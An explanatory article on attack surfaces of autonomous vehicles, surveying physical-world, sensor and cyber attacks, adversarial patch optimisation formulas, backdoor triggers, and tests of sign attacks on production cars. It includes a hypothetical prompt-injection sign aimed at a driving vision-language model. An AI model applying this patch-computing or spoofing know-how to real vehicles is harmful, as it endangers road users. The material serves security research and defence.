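# Attack Surfaces of Autonomous Vehicles: Physical-World, Sensor and Cyber Attacks

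## How a self-driving car works and what an attack on it is

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle in which computers do some or all of the driving. Cameras and other sensors measure the surroundings, software uses the measurements to locate the road and traffic, and the car steers, accelerates and brakes accordingly. An attack is deliberate interference with this process, meant to make the car drive wrongly or stop, or to extract information from it. It can begin outside the car, for example with a sticker on a road sign, or inside it, for example with a malicious program on one of its computers.

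Waymo, the self-driving taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, served 15 large US cities in September 2026 and completed more than half a million paid rides a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027* (2026).

How much harm an attack can do depends partly on whether a person is watching the road. The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) grades automation from level 0, where the car at most issues warnings, to level 5, where it can drive anywhere. At level 2 the system controls both steering and speed, but the driver must watch throughout and be ready to take over at any moment. At level 4 the car needs no driver at all, provided it stays within its operational design domain, meaning the places and conditions for which its makers designed it. (Level 3 lies awkwardly between: the driver may look away but must take over when the system asks.)

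Tesla works at both levels. Its customers use Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a level 2 product that checks the driver's attention by camera. According to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), this monitoring has become less strict in the faster driving profiles. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) reports that most of Tesla's robotaxis in Texas and Florida run with no safety monitor aboard, and that the company's newest model, the Cybercab, has no steering wheel or pedals. A Cybercab passenger therefore can't press the accelerator if a false obstacle makes the car brake, as an attentive driver of a level 2 car can.

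### From sensor to steering

Suppose a delivery van has broken down in the car's lane, eighty metres ahead. First, the car's sensors collect data on the van. A camera records an image, a lidar sends out laser pulses and returns a three-dimensional cloud of points, and a radar measures distance and speed. Waymo uses all three, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), because lidar gives precise geometry, cameras capture signs and the colour of traffic lights, and radar still works in heavy rain or fog that blocks a camera's view.

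Perception is the software that turns this raw data into a list of objects, lanes, signs and lights. Merging several sensors' data into one estimate is called sensor fusion. The van becomes an entry in the list with little detail, because an object detector typically outputs only a box and a class label (Kapse, 2026, *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*). A man waving traffic past from behind the van may get a box of his own, but the box and label don't record that he is waving.

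Tracking links entries across frames when they belong to the same object in these lists. It outputs a track, which records the object's positions over time and therefore also gives its speed. If the detector misses the van in a single frame, the track usually continues.

Localization determines the car's own position to within a fraction of a lane. It combines satellite positioning, motion sensors and often lidar or camera data, and many driverless cars compare these with an HD map, a road map accurate to a few centimetres. An error of a metre or two in the car's position could shift the van on the map from the travel lane to the parking strip.

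Prediction uses the tracks to estimate where each road user will be over the next few seconds. The van will probably stay where it is, but the cyclist is about to swing around it, so the cyclist's forecast matters more. Planning combines these forecasts with the car's position and route to produce a trajectory, such as a gentle stop or a lane change once the neighbouring lane is clear. Control turns the trajectory into steering angles, throttle and braking.

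Each stage works from the output of the one before it, so an error can pass through all of them. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a form of survey common in security research), describe two ways that a false vehicle made of lidar points could cause a car to brake hard. In the first, the false vehicle appears so close that the planner has to brake at once. This is difficult because attackers struggle to fake objects within about five metres of a modern lidar. In the second, the false vehicle appears at a middling distance and moves. The tracking module follows it from frame to frame, the prediction module extends its motion into the car's path, and the planner brakes for a collision that is still some seconds away. Zhang and colleagues judge the second way more feasible. Their conclusion comes from analysis rather than road tests, but it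 shows that modules nobody has tampered with can make an attack easier.

The later stages can also keep an error from affecting the drive. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 53 papers on the security of driving AI, notes that a missed detection may have no effect if the object is still far away or if tracking makes up for the miss.

### One model or many

Engineers call this chain of separate programs a modular architecture. The alternative is an end-to-end model, a single neural network that turns sensor data into driving commands. Kapse describes an early example, ALVINN, a 1989 network with just 29 units in its hidden layer that steered a vehicle using a coarse camera image and laser range finder readings. A modular system lets engineers trace a fault to the program that caused it, but the hand-built connections between its programs lose information. An end-to-end model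 keeps whatever information proves useful in training, but its errors are hard to explain.

In 2022 Shen and colleagues wrote that industry relied predominantly on modular systems and that end-to-end designs were "only for demonstration purposes". That is no longer true. Tesla replaced its older code with an end-to-end design some years ago. FSD version 15 began to reach early-access customers in November 2026, and Tesla's notes for it list an upgrade to "every part of the end-to-end driving network". Customers' cars and the robotaxis use the same part of that network to process camera images.

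Waymo's cars are harder to classify. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model in three parts. A sensor fusion encoder quickly merges camera, lidar and radar data. A vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's trajectory. Corrections flow back through all three parts during training, so the system is end-to-end in that sense. But the encoder still outputs a readable list of objects, and a separate onboard program checks every proposed trajectory. In its 2026 post, Waymo rejects "pure" end-to-end driving because nobody can see how such a model reaches a decision.

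The dispute over "end-to-end" driving systems is partly about what the term means. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, who uses it to describe how a system is trained, not how it is built. The article also points to a "safety expert sub-system" in a diagram of the supposedly single model made by Wayve, a British competitor, and suggests that Wayve and Tesla may play down how modular their systems are. Nearly all the evidence comes from companies describing their own products, often to investors, so the safest reading is that the big fleets train their networks end to end and differ in how many readable intermediate results they keep.

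This development complicates the study of attacks, because most published attacks target a detector inside a modular chain. Of the work that Shen and colleagues surveyed, no more than 6.2% targeted end-to-end driving, and in 2025 Zhang and colleagues still set such designs aside as "unusual". Removing the van from an object list has an obvious effect on a planner that reads only that list, but the effect is less clear on a planner that also receives thousands of learned numbers about the scene. A trajectory check like Waymo's can reject a dangerous plan, but if it relies on the same false picture of the road as the planner, the plan will look safe.

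### What surrounds the driving software

All of this software needs a computer fast enough to run it in the car. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) says that its system makes its driving decisions entirely on board, within milliseconds, on hardware that works like two independent engines. Both run the full workload, and if one develops a fault, the other takes over. This design protects well against a broken chip but less well against an attacker whose false data reaches both engines.

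The programs on the computer exchange data through middleware, software that carries messages between them and sets the order in which they run. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (Curran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) names the Robot Operating System (ROS) as by far the most common example; Cyber RT is another. Middleware also has to meet deadlines. If the program that measures the distance to the van finishes late, the car may already have hit it. Engineers call a deadline "hard" when missing it can be catastrophic. ROS came out of robotics research, and its original version does not check who is sending a message.

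The in-vehicle network connects the driving computer to the brakes. In most cars it includes a CAN bus (controller area network), a shared line that Bosch developed in the 1980s so that a car's control units could exchange messages without a separate wire for every pair. Each unit broadcasts short messages that every other unit can read. An identifier in each message indicates its priority and its content, such as a wheel speed or a brake request, but the classic design includes no proof of the sender. Designers of the time assumed that any device on the line was legitimate. Cars with many cameras also need faster links, but steering and brake commands often still travel over CAN.

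The system also depends on things outside the car, such as HD maps, which have to be made and kept current. Waymo treats its map as one more input beside the sensors, useful in poor visibility. It says an automated system keeps the map up to date, so that the onboard computer can devote its processing to what is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. Companies differ in how much they rely on maps. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has listed the inputs to its network as camera images, navigation maps and data on the car's own motion, according to Teslarati.

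Self-driving cars also receive software from outside. A single Tesla release can change how a car handles road signs, school zones, parking and driver monitoring, and the navigation model in version 15 learned its routes from data that the fleet had collected. Waymo's cars also send driving logs back to the company. Waymo says that a model called the Critic searches these logs for poor behaviour, engineers use what it finds as training data, and the company sends the improved driving model back to the cars. The company's servers therefore store records of past driving and also supply the software that controls how the cars will drive. This dependence may spread to private cars. UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026), citing a report by the website Electrek, says that Tesla may let customers' cars drive without supervision from the second quarter of 2027,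 but only as part of a robotaxi network that Tesla manages.

Finally, remote operators advise or steer driverless cars that cannot proceed alone, for instance when a crash scene blocks the road. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) lists such staff among the things Waymo needs to grow, and UA.News writes that they "remotely control" cars in problematic situations. That is a journalist's wording, and it seems to conflict with Waymo's statement that the driving decisions happen on board. The difference matters because a stolen operator account is much less useful to an attacker if the operator can only suggest a path, which the car's own software then checks, than if the operator can steer the car.

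### The vocabulary of attacks

A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can influence it. For a self-driving car, these are the road scene, the sensors, the computers, the in-vehicle network, the map, the update channel, the company's servers and the remote operator's link. An attack vector is the route or means an attack uses, such as a printed pattern on a stop sign or a counterfeit satellite signal. Researchers commonly group vectors by whether they alter the scene, the sensor's measurement or the computer system.

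Many attacks on the scene rely on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered by calculation so that a learned model gives the wrong answer, often without a person noticing anything odd. If a model f correctly assigns the label y to an image x, the attacker looks for a change δ, small by some measure, such that f(x + δ) is no longer y. An attacker with access to the model can find δ by solving an optimisation problem. This is harder on the road, because the attacker cannot edit the camera's pixels and must make a physical object that still fools the model as the car approaches and the light changes. Early opinion was that physical attacks would not work. Shen and colleagues recall a 2017 paper whose title declared that there was no need to worry about adversarial examples in the object detectors of autonomous vehicles. Two papers demonstrated successful physical attacks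 the following year.

How widely an attack result applies depends heavily on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has complete knowledge of the system, including the design and internal values of its models. In a gray-box attack, the attacker lacks some of this knowledge, usually the model's internal values. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the internals and may, for example, compute a pattern against their own model and hope that it also fools the target. Of the attacks that Shen and colleagues surveyed, 66.7% were white-box, 24.1% gray-box and 9.3% black-box. White-box access is a fair assumption for open-source driving software, which anyone can download. For a commercial fleet, it requires a leak, an insider or extensive reverse engineering, so a white-box result proves that a weakness exists but is weak evidence of how easily an outsider could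 find it.

Security researchers also sort attacks by the property they violate.

Integrity means that the system's data and outputs are correct. A pattern on a stop sign violates integrity if it keeps the detector from reporting the sign, and the car may then drive through the junction without stopping.

Confidentiality means that private information stays private. Curran and colleagues cite an attack in which a malicious program on the car's computer observes how the localization software uses the processor's cache, a small fast memory, and infers the car's location from the pattern. The attacker learns where the passenger goes without affecting how the car drives.

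Availability means that a service works when its users need it. A driving module is available if it delivers its output on time to the modules downstream. If an attacker makes the perception program hang, the planner receives the object list too late to stop for the van, or not at all.

Shen and colleagues found that 96.3% of the attacks in their survey violated integrity, 3.7% violated confidentiality and none violated availability. The survey's definition of availability partly explains the last figure. Several of the attacks strand a car in traffic by making it detect an obstacle that is not there or a traffic light that never turns green. A passenger would say the service had become unavailable, but the survey counts these attacks as integrity violations because the module delivered its output on time and the output was false.

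## How physical-world, sensor and cyber attacks are told apart

A self-driving car may run a stop sign because someone stuck a printed pattern on the sign, someone is shining a laser into the camera, or a malicious program is deleting the sign from the object list. All three attacks violate integrity and leave the planner with the same faulty list. They differ in where the attacker intervenes, which affects who could carry out the attack and what could stop it. Engineers can retrain a model to recognise a defaced sign, but retraining won't stop a program that edits the model's output.

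Shen and colleagues distinguished physical-world, sensor and cyber attacks in their 2022 survey. Later surveys have kept some of their terms but redefined others.

### The definitions

Shen and colleagues divide attacks into physical-layer and cyber-layer attacks. In a physical-layer attack, the attacker uses physical means to tamper with sensor inputs. This is a physical-world attack if the attacker changes the driving environment, and a sensor attack if the attacker exploits a property of a particular sensor to inject a wrong measurement. A cyber-layer attack requires internal access to the driving system, the computer it runs on, or its development environment.

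Physical-world attacks change an object's texture (the look of its surface), shape or position. For texture attacks, researchers have put computed patterns on stop signs, road surfaces, vehicles, clothes and billboards, using posters, stickers, projectors and digital displays. Shape attacks use an object whose geometry makes a detector err, such as a 3D-printed traffic cone or rock. Position attacks put an ordinary object in a calculated place. In the survey's example, a drone holds a board at a calculated point in the air, and the lidar detector then misses the vehicle ahead.

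Sensor attacks vary with the physics of the sensor. In lidar spoofing, the attacker fires a laser at the lidar to add false points to its point cloud. In radar spoofing, radio signals make the radar register objects at distances and angles the attacker chooses. In GPS spoofing, counterfeit satellite signals make the receiver compute a false position. Light sent into a camera can cause bright spots, lens flare or coloured stripes. Sound can disturb inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. Some cameras use these sensors to steady the picture, so sound can also blur an image. The survey also lists a translucent film with coloured spots, stuck on the camera lens.

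The list has since grown. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of 48 studies of attacks on perception, includes electromagnetic interference as another way to inject false lidar points. The 2022 definition covers this attack because the interference acts on the sensor's circuits and doesn't change the road.

Shen and colleagues list two sub-types of cyber-layer attack: backdoors, and malware and software compromise. In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with a model's training data or training algorithm so that the model gives a chosen wrong output when a particular trigger appears. Malware and software compromise includes programs that read or alter sensor data, programs that run beside the driving software to spy on it, and compromised ROS nodes. ROS nodes are programs that exchange messages through the middleware, so an attacker who controls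 one can change what the other modules receive.

### One test for all three

These definitions come down to a single test: what does the attacker alter, and what access does altering it take?

In a physical-world attack, the attacker alters something on or near the road, and the sensors measure the altered scene correctly. The attacker only needs access to a place that is usually open to the public. In a sensor attack, the scene is unchanged but a sensor measures it incorrectly, and the attacker must get a signal into the sensor or put something on it. In a cyber attack, the attacker alters software, a model, or stored or transmitted data, and needs a way into the systems that hold or carry them.

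An ordinary camera is often enough to tell the two physical-layer kinds of attack apart. A photograph of the street would show the sticker, the odd-looking cone and the drone with its board, but not the injected lidar points or the counterfeit satellite signal.

The test for telling these attacks apart has to apply to the first thing the attacker alters, because errors spread from there. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) classifies 21 papers in which an attack led to a failure in how the vehicle drove. One of the papers describes malware that adds noise to the outputs of object detection, tracking and sensor fusion, so that the car behaves as if the vehicle ahead had vanished or a neighbouring vehicle were moving into its lane. A skilled lidar spoofer might produce much the same effect, but the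 malware is a cyber-layer attack because the attacker needed access to the car's software and did not have to deceive a sensor.

An attacker's knowledge of a system is separate from their access to it. Suppose someone steals a copy of a company's detection model and uses it to compute a pattern for a stop sign. The theft is a break-in, but the attack on the car is a physical-world attack, because the pattern goes on a public sign and may fool any car that runs the model. Most of the papers that Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues reviewed assume, as in this example, that the attacker has full knowledge of the model but knows little about the rest of the system.

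### Hard cases

Shen and colleagues treat projection as a way of changing texture, so projecting the image of a pedestrian onto the road is a physical-world attack. The camera accurately records the image on the road, and a human driver would see it too. If the attacker pointed the beam at the camera instead, it would be a sensor attack, because the sub-type for lasers and infrared covers only light sent directly into the sensor.

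An infrared laser aimed at a traffic sign is harder to classify. The beam changes how the sign looks to a camera, but a person standing beside the sign notices nothing. Khan and colleagues classify the attack as "physical-world" by attack surface and as "signal spoofing" by mechanism. It meets the test for a physical-world attack because the beam strikes the sign and the camera correctly measures the reflected light. But a passer-by's photograph is no longer a reliable check, because whether it shows the change depends on how much infrared that camera lets through.

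A translucent film placed on a camera resembles a sticker on a road sign. It carries a computed pattern, the attacker sends no signal, and the camera's electronics work normally. Shen and colleagues still class it as a sensor attack because it leaves the road unchanged. The film's spots move with the car and appear in frame after frame, while a second camera a few centimetres away has a clear view. The film fits the category less well on access, since most sensor attacks work from a distance and this one requires the attacker to touch the car.

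**GPS spoofing that corrupts lidar data.** A lidar scans while the car is moving, so software must correct each scan for the car's motion. Zhang and colleagues explain that this correction can use satellite positioning. If an attacker falsifies the position, the correction distorts the point cloud and the detector may miss objects. This is a sensor attack because it deceives the GPS receiver and requires a transmitter within radio range.

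The 2022 survey names its sub-types after the sensor the attacker deceives. In this attack that sensor is GPS, but the data that goes wrong is the lidar's, so an engineer who looked only under lidar spoofing would not find it. Surveys also differ on where to put it. Shen and colleagues list it as GPS spoofing used against lidar detection. Khan and colleagues place what is evidently the same paper among attacks on lidar and say that it manipulates trajectory prediction, although the trajectory the attacker falsifies is the victim's own.

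Electromagnetic interference can also switch a lidar off, according to Zhang and colleagues. A lidar that is off reports nothing, so this attack does not quite fit the definition, which refers to false measurements. But the attacker's target and access are the same as in spoofing, so it would be odd to put the two attacks in different groups.

Zhang and colleagues also describe an attack that combines sound with a printed patch. The patch alone has no effect on the detector, which errs only when sound disturbs the camera's stabiliser at the same time. The attack is therefore both a physical-world attack and a sensor attack. Shen and colleagues allow for such overlap in their survey, where the shares for the three kinds of attack add up to slightly more than 100%, so at least one attack is counted under two kinds.

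In a backdoor attack triggered by a billboard, the attacker corrupts the model's training and then, possibly months later, puts up a roadside billboard with the trigger on it. Someone who found only the billboard would take it for an ordinary adversarial patch. Shen and colleagues classify the attack as cyber-layer, and the test supports them, because the billboard would not work on a model with clean training. The classification does lose some information, since the attack could be stopped by those who guard the training data or those who inspect the road, and the label points only to the first group.

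An attacker can mislead the victim's prediction software by driving so that it forecasts a manoeuvre that never comes, such as a sudden cut across the victim's lane, and the victim brakes. In 2022 Shen and colleagues knew of no attack on prediction and suggested this one as a direction for research. Zhang and colleagues cite several attacks on prediction. This is a physical-world attack because the attacker alters the scene by moving a vehicle through it, and needs only a car and access to the road. The nearest sub-type is "object position", though the attack depends on the car's whole path rather than a single position.

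The case is hard to classify under this scheme because the first error appears in the forecast. The sensors measure the attacker's car correctly, perception reports it correctly, and a witness might see only poor driving. The case also shows why the test should include the attacker's access. As Shen and colleagues point out, the attacker's car has to behave like a real object, with a consistent type, an unbroken history and a reasonable speed. An attacker who controls a ROS node and wants the same error can send the prediction module any data, including physically impossible motion such as a truck jumping sideways.

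Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues describe a case that looks almost identical from the roadside. The attacker poisons a model that controls driving in congested traffic, so that a certain combination of the attacker's speed and position triggers the victim's car to accelerate or brake wrongly. This is a cyber-layer attack for the same reason as the billboard case.

**False data from another vehicle.** In collaborative perception, cars exchange sensor data by radio so that each can detect things hidden from its own sensors. One paper in the review by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues shows how an attacker can exploit this exchange to add objects to the victim's picture of the road or remove them. The attacker falsifies a message, while the scene stays unchanged and the victim's sensors work normally.

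Taken literally, none of the three definitions covers false data sent by another vehicle. A cyber-layer attack requires "internal access", but this attacker may own a car that legitimately takes part in the exchange and may never break into the victim's computer. Shen and colleagues seem to mean something broader, because the neglected cyber-layer routes they list include the channels for HD map updates and for remote operators, both of which link the car to the outside. It makes sense to count the services and senders that a car trusts as part of the cyber layer, and false data from another vehicle then belongs there.

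The last case, text on a sign, is hypothetical here, and a scheme from 2022 barely covers it. Some driving systems, including Waymo's, now include a vision-language model. Suppose someone puts up a board with wording that such a model treats as an instruction, for instance to drive into a closed lane. This is a physical-world attack, carried out through the board's texture, because the attacker altered the roadside and needed no other access.

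An adversarial patch works because the model misreads what is in front of it. In this case the model reads the words correctly but fails to separate text it has seen from instructions its engineers have given it. Chatbots have a similar weakness, known as prompt injection, in which a model follows commands hidden in a document. The test gives a clear answer about the attacker but is a poor guide to the defence, which depends more on how the software handles instructions than on how well it recognises signs.

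### Other ways to sort the same attacks

Other authors start from different questions, and the same attack can land in quite different places.

| Attack | Shen and colleagues | Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image projected on a road or sign | Physical-world | Outside | Camera attack | Physical-world surface, signal-spoofing class |
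| GPS spoofing that distorts lidar data | Sensor | No example | Satellite spoofing, traced to lidar detection | Lidar attack |
| Backdoor with a physical trigger | Cyber-layer | Inside, during training | Physical object | Data poisoning |
| False data from another vehicle | No example | Inside, while the model runs | Out of scope | No example |
| Car driven to mislead prediction | Physical-layer, as future work | No example | Physical object or behaviour | No example |

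Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues classify attacks by how far inside the system the attacker has to be. An outside attacker can only change the environment or interfere with the sensors. An inside attacker either manipulates the model's input while the car is driving or manipulates the training data beforehand. This helps in judging how likely an attack is, since the attacker needs more permissions at each step inward. However, it puts a sticker and a laser in the same group, although a car with several kinds of sensor may cope with them very differently. The scheme partly makes up for this because it also records whether the attacker can manipulate the environment, the sensors, the software or the model.

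The reviewers did not always agree on these classifications. At least two people classified each paper, filling 228 cells of a shared spreadsheet, and they had major disagreements over about 20 cells and minor ones over about 80. The attacker's knowledge was among the most contested categories. Papers often left their assumptions about the attacker unstated, so the reviewers had to infer them from the description of the algorithm.

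Surveys can classify the same attack differently. SlowTrack, for example, slows perception down by making the detector report large numbers of false boxes. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues count it as an inside attack, in which the attacker edits the model's input directly, while Khan and colleagues count it as a physical-world attack. The classifications probably differ because researchers can test a pattern by editing digital images even when they imagine an attacker printing it, so a reviewer may classify either the experiment or the attack it simulates. This can make attack counts from different surveys hard to compare.

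Access can also mean how close the attacker must be. The film on the lens requires touch, a laser requires a line of sight, a false satellite signal requires radio range, and someone with a stolen password to a company's servers may be on another continent. Sorting by distance helps in deciding what to guard, because a locked depot keeps strangers away from the lens but doesn't protect against the stolen password. However, it doesn't distinguish attacks by what goes wrong in the car. It would group the film with a device plugged into the car's internal network, though the two attacks have almost nothing in common except that the attacker stood next to the vehicle. The attacker's distance can also change over time. Someone who put up a sticker may be long gone when a car reaches it, while someone aiming a laser usually has to be there.

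Zhang and colleagues sort 121 papers by the path an error takes. They draw each attack as a graph whose points are the attacker's action, the errors in successive modules and the physical result, such as a collision. Each link has a condition, such as the lidar dominating sensor fusion. They also grade the errors on criteria including how precisely the attacker controls them and how reliably they persist from frame to frame. An attack that succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames can't receive the top grade for persistence. Two specialists drew every graph independently and then settled their differences.

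This approach handles GPS spoofing that corrupts lidar data well, because the graph shows both the deceived receiver and the distorted point cloud. It also shows what has to happen before a false detection reaches the brakes, which the three-way scheme does not. The approach is narrower, though, because besides end-to-end driving, Zhang and colleagues exclude network attacks on connected vehicles and systems built on foundation models (large general-purpose models). Their graphs therefore do not cover false data from another car or instructions on a sign. The grades are expert judgements on a coarse scale, not measurements.

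Papers define "sensor attack" differently. Zhang and colleagues use it for nearly everything that ends up in sensor data, including stickers on signs, oddly shaped objects and cars driven to mislead prediction, though their own summary lists the affected sensor for that last attack as not applicable. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues call a 3D-printed traffic cone that both camera and lidar miss a "physical sensor-based attack", while Shen and colleagues consider the cone clearly a physical-world attack. A claim that "sensor attacks" are common or easy therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition is meant.

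Khan and colleagues describe each study along seven dimensions, including the sensor involved, the attacker's goal and the stage at which the attacker interferes. The attacker can interfere with the raw input, the processing, or the fusion of several sensors' data, which happens either early (before detection) or late (after each sensor has produced its own detections). They derive 20 attack methods from the combinations and treat two methods as separate if the medium, the targeted module or the physical principle differs. For example, creating false lidar points with a laser and creating them with electromagnetic interference are separate methods. The main benefit is that gaps become easy to find. None of the studies they cover, for example, connects GPS spoofing to errors in semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every part of a scene as road, pavement, vehicle and so on.

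The scheme has no cyber category. Its only two attack surfaces are physical-world and sensor, and backdoors appear as "data poisoning" without a surface for the break-in that makes the poisoning possible. Khan and colleagues call for research on malware that would slowly corrupt a lidar's calibration, but such malware has no obvious place in either surface. Their account of the sensor surface is also confusing, because in one passage they describe sensor attacks as coming from "inside the circuit", yet their examples include laser beams and radio signals from outside the car.

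The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) bases its approach on the needs of organisations that operate vehicles. Its Autonomous Vehicle Cyber-Attack Taxonomy (AV|CAT) describes an attack by its vector, target, consequences and outcome, according to HSToday, a publication on homeland security. A security team can use it to trace an attack from the exploited weakness to the resulting damage, and choose countermeasures along the way. CISA's guidance covers risks to the business, such as stolen proprietary data and interrupted operations, as well as risks to the vehicle, so it suits a delivery company estimating what a breach would cost. A perception engineer would still need to find out whether a false obstacle came from a cardboard box, a laser or a compromised program, because each needs a different repair.

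## Attacks that change the scene around the car

Camera-based detection of STOP signs is the most popular target in research on attacks against driving AI, according to Shen and colleagues. In a hiding attack, a printed pattern keeps the detector from reporting a sign that is there, and the car may drive through the junction. In an appearing attack, the detector reports a sign that isn't there, and the car may brake for no reason. Attackers use the same calculation for both, but aim for a different detector output.

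### Computing an adversarial patch

An adversarial patch is a printed or projected pattern computed to make a vision model err. Suppose an attacker wants to hide a STOP sign with a sticker. They start with a photograph of the road that shows the sign, and choose the part of the sign that the sticker will cover. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, insert a patch into an image with a formula that, in simpler notation, reads:

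x′ = x ⊙ (1 − m) + δ ⊙ m

Here x is the photograph, δ is the patch, and x′ is the photograph with the patch in place. The mask m has one value per pixel, 1 where the patch goes and 0 everywhere else, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The first term keeps the photograph outside the patch, and the second fills in the patch.

The attacker runs the detector on x′ and computes a loss, which measures how far the output is from the one they want, here an object list without a STOP sign. A program calculates how a slight change to each pixel of the patch would affect the loss, adjusts the pixels to reduce it, and repeats until the detector no longer reports the sign.

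The resulting patch works on one photograph and usually fails on the road. As the car approaches, the sign grows from a few pixels to a large shape, the angle changes, and a cloud may cover the sun. Expectation over transformation, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018), deals with this by averaging the loss over many views:

min over δ of E[ L( f( x ⊙ (1 − t(m)) + t(δ) ⊙ t(m) ), y ) ]

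- δ is the patch, which the attacker can change.
- x is a road photograph with a STOP sign in it, drawn at random from a collection.
- t is a viewing condition, drawn at random from a range T of distances, angles and lighting. One draw might be "twenty metres away, slightly to the left, overcast". Then t(δ) is the patch as it would look under that condition, and t(m) is the mask, resized and turned to match.
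- f is the detector.
- y is the output the attacker wants, in this case "no STOP sign".
- L is the loss, which is small when the detector's output is close to y.
- E is the expectation, the average over all the random draws of x and t. "Min over δ" means that the attacker looks for the patch with the lowest average loss.

For an appearing attack, y becomes "STOP sign" and the photographs show a road without one. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describe ShapeShifter, an early success of the method. In physical tests, its altered STOP signs caused a widely used detector to report other objects instead.

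A patch that lowers a detector's average confidence can still fail at some distances. Suppose the detector's confidence in a patched sign is 0.1 at ten metres, 0.1 at twenty and 0.9 at thirty. The average is below 0.4, but the car still detects the sign at thirty metres. Sun and colleagues therefore optimise the patch for the worst case instead of the average. One part of their program improves the patch while another changes the background and the car's navigation signals, within limits, to make the patch fail.

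Attackers also want people not to notice the attack. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DiffSign, which uses an image generator to make posters that look like street art or a logo but that a detector reports as a traffic sign. Its loss has two parts. The first takes the detector's boxes that best overlap the poster and averages the squared gap between the reporting threshold and each box's confidence in the target sign, counting boxes already above the threshold as zero. The second keeps the picture close to a written description, such as a ghost painted on a sign. Without the first part, the attack worked in 0.9% of digital tests. Without the second, it still worked in 88.6%, but the posters often contained the word "STOP", which made the attack easier for people to notice.

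### Sign attacks on production cars

Security researchers had reason to think that such patches would work on cars people can buy. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes altered speed limit signs that consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving, and claims to be the first demonstration of its kind. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) later tested three published hiding attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) on four popular 2023 and 2024 car models in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at a security conference in February 2025.

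The team had no access to the cars' software, so they computed each pattern against two public detectors and hoped it would also work on the cars. Some cars recognised only STOP signs or only speed limit signs, which left 30 combinations of attack, public detector, car and sign. Only two worked, a success rate of 6.67%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between academic models. Both successful combinations hid a STOP sign from the same car in all three runs.

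Wang and colleagues traced part of the gap to the cars' memory. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its location, whereas ordinary object tracking usually drops a lost object within three seconds. A hiding attack must therefore work throughout the approach, while an appearing attack needs to work only once.

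The car's approach can be divided into k stretches, each long enough for the car to notice and remember a sign. If an attack works in each stretch with independent probability p, a hiding attack succeeds overall with probability pᵏ, because it must work in every stretch, and an appearing attack with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, because it needs to work in only one. With p at 50% and five stretches, these are about 3% and 97%. A conventional score, the average over all frames, would be 50% for both attacks.

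Wang and colleagues rescored the three hiding attacks with a fuller version of this calculation. The table compares those scores, which assume the attacker knows the detector completely, with the results on the production cars.

| Hiding attack | Average over frames | Estimate with memory | Combinations that worked on production cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 (2018) | 56.8% | 6.6% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB (2019) | 87.1% | 45.1% | 1 of 10 |
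| FTE (2022) | 47.5% | 5.2% | 0 of 10 |

The early papers showed that a physical pattern can make a detector miss a sign, and the two successes show that this can happen on a production car. However, the early papers' success rates did not carry over to production cars. FTE is the clearest example. Its original paper reported a success on one unnamed production car, but Wang and colleagues could not repeat it on any of the cars they tested.

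Memory cannot explain every failed attack, because the one car that did not remember signs resisted all six patterns tried on it, and the car that was fooled by two of them did remember signs. The simplest explanation for the other failures is that the patterns never fooled the cars' own models. The tests also took place at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park. At that speed, a car that starts about fifty metres away takes more than twenty seconds to reach the sign, compared with the two to five seconds that Wang and colleagues assume for normal driving, so a hiding attack has to work for much longer. The team also estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure is generous, since it counts all the sales of five brands, one of which the team named only to disguise the other four.

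Appearing attacks have worked far better. Ma and colleagues drove two production cars from leading brands past DiffSign posters, ten times for each scenario. The cars displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" sign in 97% of runs. After every run, the team moved the car away to clear its memory of earlier detections.

The posters also fooled the detector in outdoor recordings at distances of up to thirty metres. It reported the intended sign in 83.3% of frames overall, although the rate for the fake STOP sign fell to 47.8% at night. Even that lower rate can be enough for an attack, because the car remembers detected signs and may need only a single stretch of successful frames. In ten simulated drives, the car stopped for the DiffSign poster every time and never for three earlier appearing attacks, mainly because the detector recognised DiffSign from about thirty metres and one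 of the earlier attacks only from about fifteen.

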